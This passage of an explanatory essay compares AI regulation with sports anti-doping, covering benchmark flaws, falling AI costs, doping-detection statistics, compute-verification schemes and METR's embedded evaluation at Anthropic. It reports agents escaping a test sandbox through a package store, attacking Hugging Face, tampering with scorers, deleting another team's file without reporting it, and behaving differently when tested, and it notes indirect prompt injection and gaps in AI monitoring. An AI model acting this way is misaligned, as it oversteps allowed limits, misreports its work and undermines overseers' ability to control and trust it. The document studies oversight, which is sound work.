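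*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an economic study of AI prices, shows why such errors matter for a threshold. It combined 21,024 observations of posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores. Excluding benchmarks suspected of contamination, meaning that models might have seen the questions in training, hardly changed the ranking of models. But it moved the estimated annual fall in quality-adjusted prices by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. Flawed tests may thus rank models correctly but mismeasure the gaps between them. A rule for "the three most capable models" could still cover the right models despite such flaws, but a rule for every model that scores above 70% might not.

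A fixed threshold would go out of date even with a perfect test. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did so for 0.04 cents a question.

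If prices fell by a constant 13-fold a year, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. In practice, prices fall fastest when a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down.

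These figures are for running a model, so they do not show how fast a limit on training compute goes out of date. Benchmark questions are also tidier than real work. Zhu's quality-adjusted price per token, the unit of text by which developers charge, only about halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because models that reason at length increased token use faster than the price of tokens fell. The bank's loan agent may therefore not be getting much cheaper. But someone looking for a dangerous ability needs only the cheapest model that has it, so the Epoch AI estimate is more relevant in that case.

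The number of people who can run such a model also grows. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag between the frontier and the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card at a year or less. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's permission. If that lag also holds for dangerous abilities, a rule that binds only a few frontier developers delays their spread by about a year. The delay is useful if others use it to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the next open models will be able to attack.

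### Limits on uses

The AI Act also regulates by use. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and treats others as high-risk, including the assessment of a person's creditworthiness. Such rules go out of date slowly, because being refused a loan does the same harm whichever model is used. They also don't restrict harmless uses of the same model.

A company can get round them by redescribing what it does. The bank might say that its agent only "prepares" decisions, while an employee approves every one with a click. It might also argue that it lends to companies, not persons. WADA's catch-all for similar effects suggests defining the use by its result. Any system whose output normally determines whether an applicant gets a loan would then count as deciding on loans.

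Rules on use that apply only to products also miss what developers do before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test and entered the Medicare portal during internal research. To cover such cases, a rule would have to name internal uses, for example by requiring a waiting period before a new model is used to improve AI. It would also need narrow exemptions. Developers have good reason to test dangerous models with weaker safeguards, but a blanket exemption for safety testing would have exempted the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The therapeutic use exemption in sport is a better precedent, because athletes who need a banned drug normally have to justify the particular drug and dose in advance.

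### Required safeguards

A rule could require every bank to adopt the two safeguards the risk officers wanted, the log and the human check of refusals, so that no bank would lose customers by adopting them.

Such a rule is easy to satisfy without careful checking. If the agent refuses 600 applications a day and one employee checks them all in an eight-hour shift, each refusal gets 48 seconds. Setting a minimum time wouldn't guarantee careful checking, because an employee can spend ten minutes on a case without thinking about it. It would be better to measure whether the check works. An inspector could mix 50 deliberately wrong refusals into the queue and require the staff to find at least 45 of them.

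Safeguards also go out of date when agents find ways round them. A rule against direct internet connections might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through a store of software packages. A rule that agents must not be able to reach outside systems would have covered that case, and would still apply when later agents find another route. But a developer may not know whether it complies with such a rule until an agent gets out, so the developer would also have to let testers try to break the barrier beforehand.

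Safeguards need not make an agent much less useful. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a study of agents that use software tools, found that simple changes to the agents' working environment reduced the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, while the agents completed as many tasks as before. This implies that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

### Choosing a safer agent

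Adopters can also show restraint in their choice of agent. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

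OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The bank should not expect the same rates for loan applications, which differ from the test scenarios, but the gap is large enough to matter in its choice. Switching agents might reduce the risk considerably without a year's delay. Smaller gaps are less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place relative to its nearest competitors is uncertain.

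No single agent is the safest in every respect. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. A loan applicant could try this in an uploaded tax record, so the bank would have to compare both results. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to developers, which gives it a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks.

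If many adopters chose agents by such results, developers would have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, but also a reason to train their models for the test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to make this harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. The bank should therefore test the agent on its own most difficult applications before relying on a low score, and include some that no honest method can resolve.

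## How sport detects doping, and how much it misses

A penalty does not deter people who expect to escape it, so any rule needs a high enough *detection probability*, the chance that someone finds and proves a given violation. Sports officials have tried to raise this probability for half a century. They have become much better at finding particular drugs, but most of the evidence suggests that they still miss the majority of athletes who dope.

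### From steroid tests to THG

Athletes were using anabolic steroids to build muscle by the 1950s, but laboratories could not reliably detect the drugs until the mid-1970s. The 1976 Olympics in Montreal were the first with steroid tests. Athletes learned to stop taking steroids a few weeks before a competition, because the added muscle lasted longer than the traces in their urine.

Others switched to testosterone. The body makes it naturally, so its presence in urine does not prove doping. In the early 1980s laboratories began to measure its ratio to epitestosterone, a related substance that the body produces in similar amounts and that testosterone injections do not increase. A ratio above six to one counted as evidence of doping, and WADA later lowered the limit to four to one. But a gene variant keeps some men's ratio low even after an injection, so they could dope without exceeding the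 limit.

The blood-boosting hormone EPO could be used for longer before a test was introduced. It came onto the market as an anaemia medicine in the late 1980s, and officials first tested for it at the Sydney Olympics in 2000. In the last years before the test, cycling relied on its haematocrit limit. *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* recounts how the leader of the 1999 Giro d'Italia was removed from the race under this limit the day before the finish.

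The test introduced in 2000 distinguishes manufactured EPO from the body's own by its electrical charge. Manufactured EPO disappears from urine within days, while the red cells it produces can live for about four months. Athletes responded to the test by taking smaller doses more often, which shortened the time in which it could detect the drug.

Officials learned of the steroid THG only because an athletics coach, Trevor Graham, anonymously sent the US Anti-Doping Agency a used syringe in June 2003. A laboratory in Los Angeles identified the residue as a steroid that no drug company had ever sold. Standard tests had missed it, and running more of them would not have helped, because THG broke down when laboratories heated the sample. The laboratory developed a new test within months and found THG in urine that officials had already collected from several athletes.

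### A normal range for each athlete

Officials use the Athlete Biological Passport to look for a drug's effects on the body instead of the drug itself. Cycling introduced the passport in 2009, and WADA adopted it that December. One part tracks an athlete's blood and another tracks steroids in the urine. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* explains that a statistical model predicts the range in which an athlete's next reading should fall and updates the range after every test.

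An example with invented numbers shows how this works for haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. Suppose male athletes' natural levels average 15 grams per decilitre, with a standard deviation of 1 between athletes, and each athlete's readings vary around his own level with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before an athlete's first test, officials know only that he is a male athlete, so the range that should contain 99% of clean readings is wide, from 12.1 to 17.9.

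His first four readings average 14. The model estimates his natural level as a weighted average of this figure and the athletes' average of 15. Each weight is the precision of the figure, or one divided by its variance. The athletes' average has a weight of 1 and the four readings together have a weight of 4/0.25 = 16, so the estimate is

(1 × 15 + 16 × 14) / 17 = 14.06.

The 99% range for his next haemoglobin reading is now 12.6 to 15.5. If he takes EPO and the reading is 16, the passport flags it because it is outside his own range, even though 16 is unremarkable for a male athlete. His haematocrit would be about 48%, below cycling's old limit of 50%.

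The model also uses the OFF-score, which can reveal that an athlete has recently stopped taking EPO. The score is haemoglobin in grams per litre minus 60 times the square root of the percentage of red cells that are newly formed. An athlete with 150 grams per litre and 1% new cells scores 150 − 60 = 90. After a course of EPO, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes few new ones, so the score rises. With 165 grams per litre and 0.36% new cells, it is 165 − 36 = 129.

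A flag does not prove doping, since illness, dehydration or a stay at altitude can also change the blood. Experts review the whole profile, and officials can order more tests in the meantime. The review is necessary because a 99% range flags one clean reading in a hundred by chance. Widening the range to 99.9% would reduce these false flags to one in a thousand, but the athlete in the example could then raise his haemoglobin to almost 15.9 without being flagged.

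Athletes can also keep the changes small. In a trial published in 2011, Michael Ashenden and colleagues gave ten athletes low doses of EPO twice a week for eight weeks, and the passport flagged none of them. According to *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, a review of the research, such doses increased total haemoglobin in the body by up to 10%, and 5% is enough to improve performance at sea level. The review also notes that the researchers took no samples after the injections ended, when a shortage of new red cells might have exposed some athletes.

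*Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* reports a much better result from a trial in which the passport identified 91.3% of the cyclists who had received EPO. The paper warns that the rate could be lower in practice, because athletes may take smaller doses and testers do not know when they took them. Together, the two trials suggest that the passport does more to limit how much athletes take than to stop them from doping. This is still an improvement on the 1990s, when an athlete could take as much as his haematocrit allowed.

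### Positive tests

WADA reports that laboratories found a banned substance or evidence of a banned method in 0.80% of 288,865 samples in 2023, up from 0.77% in 2022 (Athletics Africa, *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*). The French anti-doping agency, AFLD (2026), gives WADA's figure for 2024 as 0.78%. Some athletes who test positive have a medical exemption, and other cases fail for other reasons. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, estimate that only about 60% of positive findings end in a sanction.

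These figures do not measure the *prevalence* of doping, meaning the true share of competitors who break the rule, caught or not. A positive rate also depends on which athletes officials choose, when they test them and what the laboratory can find. India's agency had 260 positives among 7,113 samples in 2024, or 3.7%, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025). China's agency, CHINADA (2026), reported 28 violations from 32,697 samples in 2025, or less than 0.1%. The two agencies count slightly different things, but that cannot explain a fortyfold gap. India's rate may be higher because more of its athletes dope, because its agency is better at choosing whom to test, or because its tests miss fewer cases.

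### Asking the athletes

Researchers have therefore asked athletes directly, using surveys that hide each person's answer. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) covers 2,167 athletes at two 2011 events, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. WADA had asked for the research.

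Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If the birthday was between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered Question A, which asked whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete answered Question B, which asked whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or a no and could not tell which question the athlete had answered.

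Suppose that 1,200 athletes take part and 550 say yes. About a third of birthdays are in the first ten days of a month, so about 400 athletes answered Question A, and half of them, 200, said yes. The other 350 yeses came from the 800 athletes who answered Question B, so about 44% of that group had doped. Chance decided who answered which question, so the same percentage should apply to all 1,200. If π is the prevalence and λ the share of yes answers, then

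λ = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × π), so π = 1.5λ − 0.25.

The survey estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships had doped in the past year (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 47.9%), as had 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games (52.4% to 61.8%). After allowing for wrong answers of several kinds, the researchers concluded that the true figures were at least 30% and 45%. Only 0.5% of tests at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games were positive, according to the University of Tübingen's *Doping study* (2017). Comparing the survey with the tests exaggerates how much the tests missed, because the survey covered a whole year and the tests could detect only what was still in an athlete's body.

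### A second survey with lower estimates

Athletes at both events had also taken another survey. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, used it to estimate a prevalence of 21.2% at the World Championships (9.7% to 32.7%) and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games (1.8% to 19.4%). This was an analysis of separate answers, as Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, although some writers have called it a reanalysis of the 2018 data.

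In the second survey, athletes read five statements and reported only how many were true. Four were about birthdays, each true for about half of all people, and the fifth was that the athlete had doped in the past year. Answers of zero and five shared one button. Counting that button as zero, the average would have been 2 if nobody had doped, and any doping should have raised it. The actual averages were 1.80 and 1.95, so the method's original formula gave a doping rate below zero.

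Many athletes must have reported too few true statements, and the estimate of doping depends on why they did. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some had ignored the instructions and picked one of the three lowest answers at random. Under that assumption, 31.9% of athletes at the World Championships and about 10% at the Pan-Arab Games answered this way. A model with no doping fitted the Pan-Arab Games answers slightly better, but the researchers rejected it as implausible.

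Ulrich and colleagues suggested in 2023 that athletes had also miscounted, because they had to keep the total in their heads. Their model gives estimates of at least 36.7% and 39.9% from the same answers. When they tried the 2022 model on invented data in which 55% of athletes had doped, it estimated 11.2%.

| Share of tests or athletes | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests at the event | 0.5% | 3.6% |
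| Yes-or-no survey, main estimate | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Yes-or-no survey, cautious minimum | 30% | 45% |
| Counting survey, 2022 model | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting survey, 2023 model | 36.7% | 39.9% |

Both surveys also asked athletes at the Pan-Arab Games about vitamins and other legal supplements, which provides a check on the doping estimates. The yes-or-no survey put past-year supplement use at 70.1%, close to what earlier research had found among elite athletes, while the counting survey put it at 8.6%. The lower figure is almost certainly too low, since Petróczi and colleagues themselves report that about 37% of athletes selected for doping control listed supplements taken in the previous three days. If the counting survey understated doping to a similar degree, its doping estimates of 21.2% and 10.6% are also too low.

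The yes-or-no survey has a weakness too. Athletes who click at random, or who always answer the harmless question, say yes about half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If the true figure at the World Championships was 21.2%, about 78% of athletes would have had to answer this way to produce the 43.6% estimate. Such answers cannot fully explain the Pan-Arab Games estimate, which was above 50%, because they never push an estimate past that level.

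Petróczi and colleagues also suggest that many people from countries with poor birth records have 1 January as their official birthday. An athlete who thought of such a person would always answer Question A and always say yes. But about 22% of the athletes would have had to choose someone with that birthday for this alone to raise the estimate from 21.2% to 43.6%. At the Pan-Arab Games, about 41% would have had to do so to raise it from 10.6% to 57.1%. Both kinds of error may have inflated the 2018 estimates, but they probably do not account for the whole difference.

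Blood data from the World Championships provide an estimate of doping that does not depend on athletes answering honestly. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) compared endurance athletes' blood values with those expected from clean and doped athletes. It estimated that 18% had used blood doping in 2011 (14% to 22%) and 15% in 2013 (12% to 19%). The researchers had expected a fall because athletics adopted the blood passport in 2011, but the intervals overlap too much to establish one. The estimates leave out steroids and other drugs that do not change these blood values, so they probably understate doping among endurance athletes. They also exclude sprinters and throwers, whose rates may differ.

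Elite athletics may also be worse than most sports. Sagoe and colleagues combined 34 studies that used indirect questions of this kind, with 46,052 participants in total. In the studies that covered several sports, they estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes had doped in the past year (8.9% to 21.1%) and 22.6% at some time in their lives. Most of the studies came from Europe, especially Germany. In those that checked, an average of 28.8% of participants had not followed the instructions. Some of the same researchers worked on the 2022 estimates, but the pooled figures draw on many other surveys. They are still far above the 1% or so of tests that are positive each year.

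A low rate of positive tests could mean that testing deters doping, because athletes who stay clean for fear of being caught don't test positive. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that athletes in sports with a high doping risk admitted to doping no more often than others. The paper suggests that more frequent testing in those sports may have had an effect. Athletes in high-risk sports may also have been less willing to admit doping. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, acknowledges that doping will never disappear entirely (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*).

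### What repeated tests achieve

One test may have little chance of catching a user, but the chances add up. If each test catches a user with probability *s*, and the tests are independent, the user passes all of *n* tests with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them catches the user is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

With *s* at 5%, ten tests catch 40% of users, and catching 90% would take 45 tests. Better timing or a longer detection window can achieve much more than extra tests by raising *s*. If *s* rises to 20%, ten tests catch 89%.

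Most athletes face far fewer than ten tests a year. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs anti-doping programmes for the Olympics and many federations, collected 41,770 samples from 17,300 athletes in 2025, or about 2.4 each. Other agencies test many of the same athletes, so the average number of tests per athlete is somewhat higher. If each test has a 5% chance of catching a user, two tests catch about 10% of users and three catch about 14%. That would be enough to explain a large gap between the share of athletes who test positive and the share who dope, even if laboratories never made a mistake.

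The formula also overstates how many users are caught, because tests are rarely independent. An athlete who passes one test because laboratories cannot detect the drug will pass the next one too. Suppose that half of all users take an undetectable drug and the other half take one that each test detects 10% of the time. The average chance of detection per test is still 5%, but ten tests now catch only 33% of users instead of 40%, and no number of tests will catch more than half. Before 2003, laboratories could not detect THG, so athletes using it could take test after test without risk.

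More tests also produce more *false positives*, which are positive results for people who complied. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 tests of clean athletes produce 10 false positives on average. A clean athlete who takes ten tests a year for ten years has an almost 10% chance of at least one.

The share of accused athletes who are innocent depends on how common doping is. Suppose officials take 10,000 samples, each from a different athlete, and that a test catches 5% of users and wrongly accuses 0.1% of the rest:

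| Share of athletes who dope | Users caught | Innocent athletes accused | Innocent share of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 10% | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 1% | 5 | about 10 | 66% |

If anti-doping worked so well that only 1% of athletes doped, two out of three accusations based on this test would be wrong. Officials would then have to require stronger proof, and they would miss more of the athletes who still doped.

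Analysing the B sample protects athletes against some laboratory errors, but not against contamination. If an athlete has eaten meat from an animal treated with a banned drug, both the A and B samples contain the drug. The laboratory's finding is then correct and may count as a violation, although the athlete never meant to dope. CHINADA analysed 3,414 meat samples and 455 supplement samples in 2025, partly to avoid such cases.

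### Stored samples

A laboratory that keeps a sample can test it again when it has better methods, so an athlete who dopes has to evade the tests of the next several years as well as today's. Suppose the first test catches 5% of users, and officials later retest half of the samples that passed, using a method that catches 30% of users. A user's total chance of being caught from a single sample rises from 5% to about 19%.

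The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has retested old samples on a large scale. Officials carried out 4,800 tests during the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The IOC later selected 1,053 of the samples for reanalysis, which led to 65 cases (German Sport University Cologne, *IOC – Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012*). Only five of these cases date from 2009, and the other 60 date from 2016, shortly before the eight-year time limit ran out (IOC factsheet, 2017).

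The results for London 2012 were similar. ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports 73 violations among 2,727 retested samples, 36 of them in weightlifting and 28 in athletics. The IOC withdrew 31 medals. Most cases involved steroids that laboratories found with a method that did not exist in 2012. It detects long-term metabolites, substances that remain in urine long after the body has broken down the drug. An athlete who stopped doping early enough to pass the original test could therefore still fail years later.

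The retests found violations in 2.7% of the London samples and about 6% of the Beijing ones. These percentages don't show how common doping was, because officials had picked samples from sports and countries where they suspected doping, based on intelligence and past results, and because even the new methods could detect only some drugs.

The delay has disadvantages too. An athlete may care more about winning now than about losing the medal in eight years, when sponsors have already paid and a career may be over. Clean athletes who should have won miss the ceremony and much of the income. The retests did have some immediate effect. According to the IOC's *Beijing 2008 and London 2012 reanalysis programme*, 41 athletes who could have competed at the 2016 Olympics in Rio were suspended. Officials have ten years instead of eight to retest samples taken since 2015. Each analysis uses up some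 of the urine, so they must choose between retesting now and waiting for a better method. No method helps if the bottle contains someone else's urine, as it did when Russian officials swapped samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics.

### Informants and police

Many of the biggest doping scandals began with a person who talked or a police search. Eight of the best-known cases since the 1980s came to light like this:

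| Case | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Ben Johnson, Olympic sprinter, 1988 | A positive test for a steroid |
| Festina cycling team, 1998 | French customs officers found drugs in a team employee's car |
| THG, 2003 | A coach sent in a syringe, while federal agents were already investigating the supplier |
| Operación Puerto, 2006 | Spanish police raided a doctor's premises and found bags of athletes' blood |
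| Lance Armstrong, 2012 | Former teammates testified |
| Florida baseball clinic, 2013 | A former associate of the clinic gave its records to a newspaper |
| Russian athletics, 2014 | A runner and her husband, a former anti-doping official, spoke to German television |
| Operation Aderlass, 2019 | An Austrian skier spoke to German television, and police raids followed |

In seven of the eight scandals, the decisive information came from outside the testing system. Most doping cases begin with a positive test and involve one athlete, so these eight are not representative. Scandals become famous because they involve many people or a star, which also makes somebody more likely to talk.

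The formula for repeated tests helps explain this. Suppose each person who knows about a doping scheme has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 30 riders, doctors and drivers know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45% a year. If only the athlete's supplier knows, the chance is 2%. Informants are therefore most useful against organised doping, where those involved also tend to have the expertise to pass tests. Athletes who dope alone are probably less skilled at avoiding a positive result.

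People's decisions to talk, like tests, are not independent of one another. In cycling, riders who spoke out risked losing their jobs and angering their friends, and Armstrong's teammates kept quiet for years. Several of them testified only after a federal investigation had pressured them to tell the truth. Once the first few had talked, the others had less reason to stay silent.

Informants can also make tests more effective, because a tip tells officials whom to test, when, and for what. A test that normally has a 5% chance of finding a drug may have a much better chance if a tip lets the tester arrive the morning after an injection. Reports through a confidential platform run by the ITA rose by 68% in 2024, although that figure does not show how many were accurate or led to a case.

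## How unsafe AI development and use could be detected

Training a frontier model is harder to hide than an injection, because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in large buildings and uses a great deal of electricity. Using a finished model leaves fewer traces. The bank's loan agent takes up a tiny part of a data centre that the bank doesn't own, and the bank itself may keep the fullest record of what the agent did. Inspectors therefore need different methods for developers and adopters.

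### Counting chips and checking what they do

*Verification* means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early verification system for AI. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers would keep enough records to prove to an inspector how they produced that snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips in secret.

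Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out a broader scheme for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Developers and cloud companies would first declare, in confidence, which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The declared work happened as described.
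- It complied with the rule, for example because the model passed a required test.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large data centre is missing from the declarations.

A developer that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a false description 90% of the time, undeclared work in a known data centre 80% of the time, and a hidden data centre 30% of the time. The developer will build a hidden data centre, so the whole system has only a 30% chance of detecting the cheating. Better detection of false descriptions, even 99%, would not change that. A second, independent way of finding hidden data centres, also with a 30% chance of success, would raise the total to 1 − 0.7² = 51%.

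The main methods differ in what they reveal, both about violations and about legitimate secrets:

| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Does it exist yet? | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip inventory** | Who owns how many chips | What the chips do, and any that never entered the inventory | Sellers have sales records, but there is no international register | Size and location of data centres |
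| **Data-centre inspection** | Whether the declared chips are there and intact | What the chips compute, and hidden sites | Nuclear inspectors do similar work, but there is no such system for AI | Layout and equipment |
| **On-chip records** | Which programs, models and data a chip used | Older chips and hacked ones | In forms that are probably too weak | Weights, code and data, unless encryption protects them |
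| **Network taps** | Data that chips exchange | Work that stays within one chip | Needs development | Weights, code and data, unless encryption protects them |
| **Power sensors and repeat calculations** | How much computing took place, and whether declared work is reproducible | Small jobs within the margin of error | Needs development | Parts of the model and its training data |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | What staff know | What loyal staff conceal | Ready to use | Anything staff know |
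| **National intelligence** | Hidden sites, messages and plans | Well-hidden activity | Yes | Anything the agency obtains, and its own sources |

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample of those registered. If 1% of the chips in a register of 100,000 have been moved to a secret site, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This method can't detect chips that were never registered, which may include smuggled ones.

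On-chip records would depend on a feature called secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could keep a log of the chip's work and sign it digitally. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could protect secrets while an inspector tests a model. The developer supplies the encrypted model, the inspector supplies encrypted test questions, and both go into a program that each side has read in advance. The hardware runs only that program and releases only a signed result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could hack the current versions, and chips without secure features might need replacing.

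Network taps and power sensors could work with the chips that data centres already have. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared training on a small set of computers that both sides guard, and check whether the results match. They would also estimate from the chips' power use how much work the chips could have done, and compare that with the declared work. For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 900,000 chip-days. If the inspectors' estimate could be off by 5%, a developer could hide 45,000 chip-days, or 500 chips running for the whole period. That is too little for most frontier training but enough to run many copies of a finished model.

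Discrepancies can also have innocent causes, such as a faulty sensor or inefficient code, so they are a reason to look further, like a flag in the biological passport. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the discrepancy, and demand a temporary shutdown of the chips only if doubts remained.

Inspectors can interview engineers separately and look for contradictions, which requires no new technology. Intelligence agencies can search for hidden data centres without the other side's consent, but they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing a source. Baker and colleagues think that methods based on people could provide some assurance soon, but that determined states could probably get around technical methods until much more research has been done.

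### Cheaper training and open models

Chip monitoring detects less dangerous training as training becomes more efficient. Suppose training an AI system to have a dangerous ability now takes 5,000 chips running for three months, and inspectors monitor every site with at least that many chips. If the computing needed halves every eight months, as Epoch AI researchers estimated for language models, then two years from now 625 of the same chips could do the training in three months. If chips also become twice as fast by then, about 310 would be enough, and a site that small would be well below the size that inspectors monitor.

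Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring cannot permanently prevent an AI ability from spreading. They see its purpose as watching the most advanced developers so that others can understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Limits on chip production, or on large experiments with new training methods, could provide more time but would have serious drawbacks.

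Open models leave an even bigger gap in detection. Inspectors could observe the original training run, but anyone who downloads the finished model can run it, or train away its safeguards, on a small number of chips. Inspectors might be able to use on-chip records or network taps to account for every use of a model as long as all copies stay encrypted on monitored chips, but they can't do this once a developer publishes the weights.

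Chip monitoring would probably not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI could truthfully have declared that it was testing its models, because the violation was what the agents did during the test. To detect it, an outsider would have needed to know how OpenAI ran its tests and what its staff had noticed in May.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could fill this gap. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of them access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said his company would do the same. In November Amodei proposed that frontier AI legislation include embedded evaluators.

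Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk team does, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) lists the exceptions, which include customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, the internal design of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to tell the METR team whatever they would tell a colleague working on the same risks.

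METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in certain categories, such as trade secrets, and makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs in one. METR may then say publicly whether it considers the removal justified and how much access it had. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access see only what the company selects and need its approval to publish.

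Anthropic cites bank supervision as a precedent. A large bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders can learn from its reports, so supervisors station examiners there permanently. But bank examiners act for the state and have a legal right to see the bank's records, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. In the October terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, which answers part of this objection, but the arrangement is still voluntary.

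Even legal powers and a large staff don't guarantee detection. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, although about 65 federal examiners worked on site at the bank. A US Senate investigation found that the bank left important data out of its reports and that the examiners didn't follow up on repeated breaches of its risk limits.

### What the evaluators have found

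METR's reviews suggest that access to private information can change an outsider's conclusions. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

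A separate METR review, published on 20 October, covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act against the company's intentions. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do serious damage, rather than because of their safeguards or training. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. 春夏冬 reports that material missing from the public version had convinced the reviewers that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. The review was done under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block it or cut any part of it, but Anthropic did neither.

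METR's largest study examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included the test scores of unreleased models, the computing power used for training and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

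METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. For this study, the company could remove anything not already public, a broader right than the October terms give it. A rival deciding whether to slow down would therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

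Rivals would also get the findings late. METR's review of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July came out on 5 November, almost four months later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can survive a lag of that length unless the firms are almost indifferent between pacing and racing. But both firms in the model reveal their progress, so the rival would need evaluators too.

It is also unclear what evaluators should measure. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that plans to "verify" and "audit" safety may be premature, because there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A doping laboratory can compare a sample with a list of banned substances, but an AI evaluator often has to make a judgement that another expert could reasonably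 dispute.

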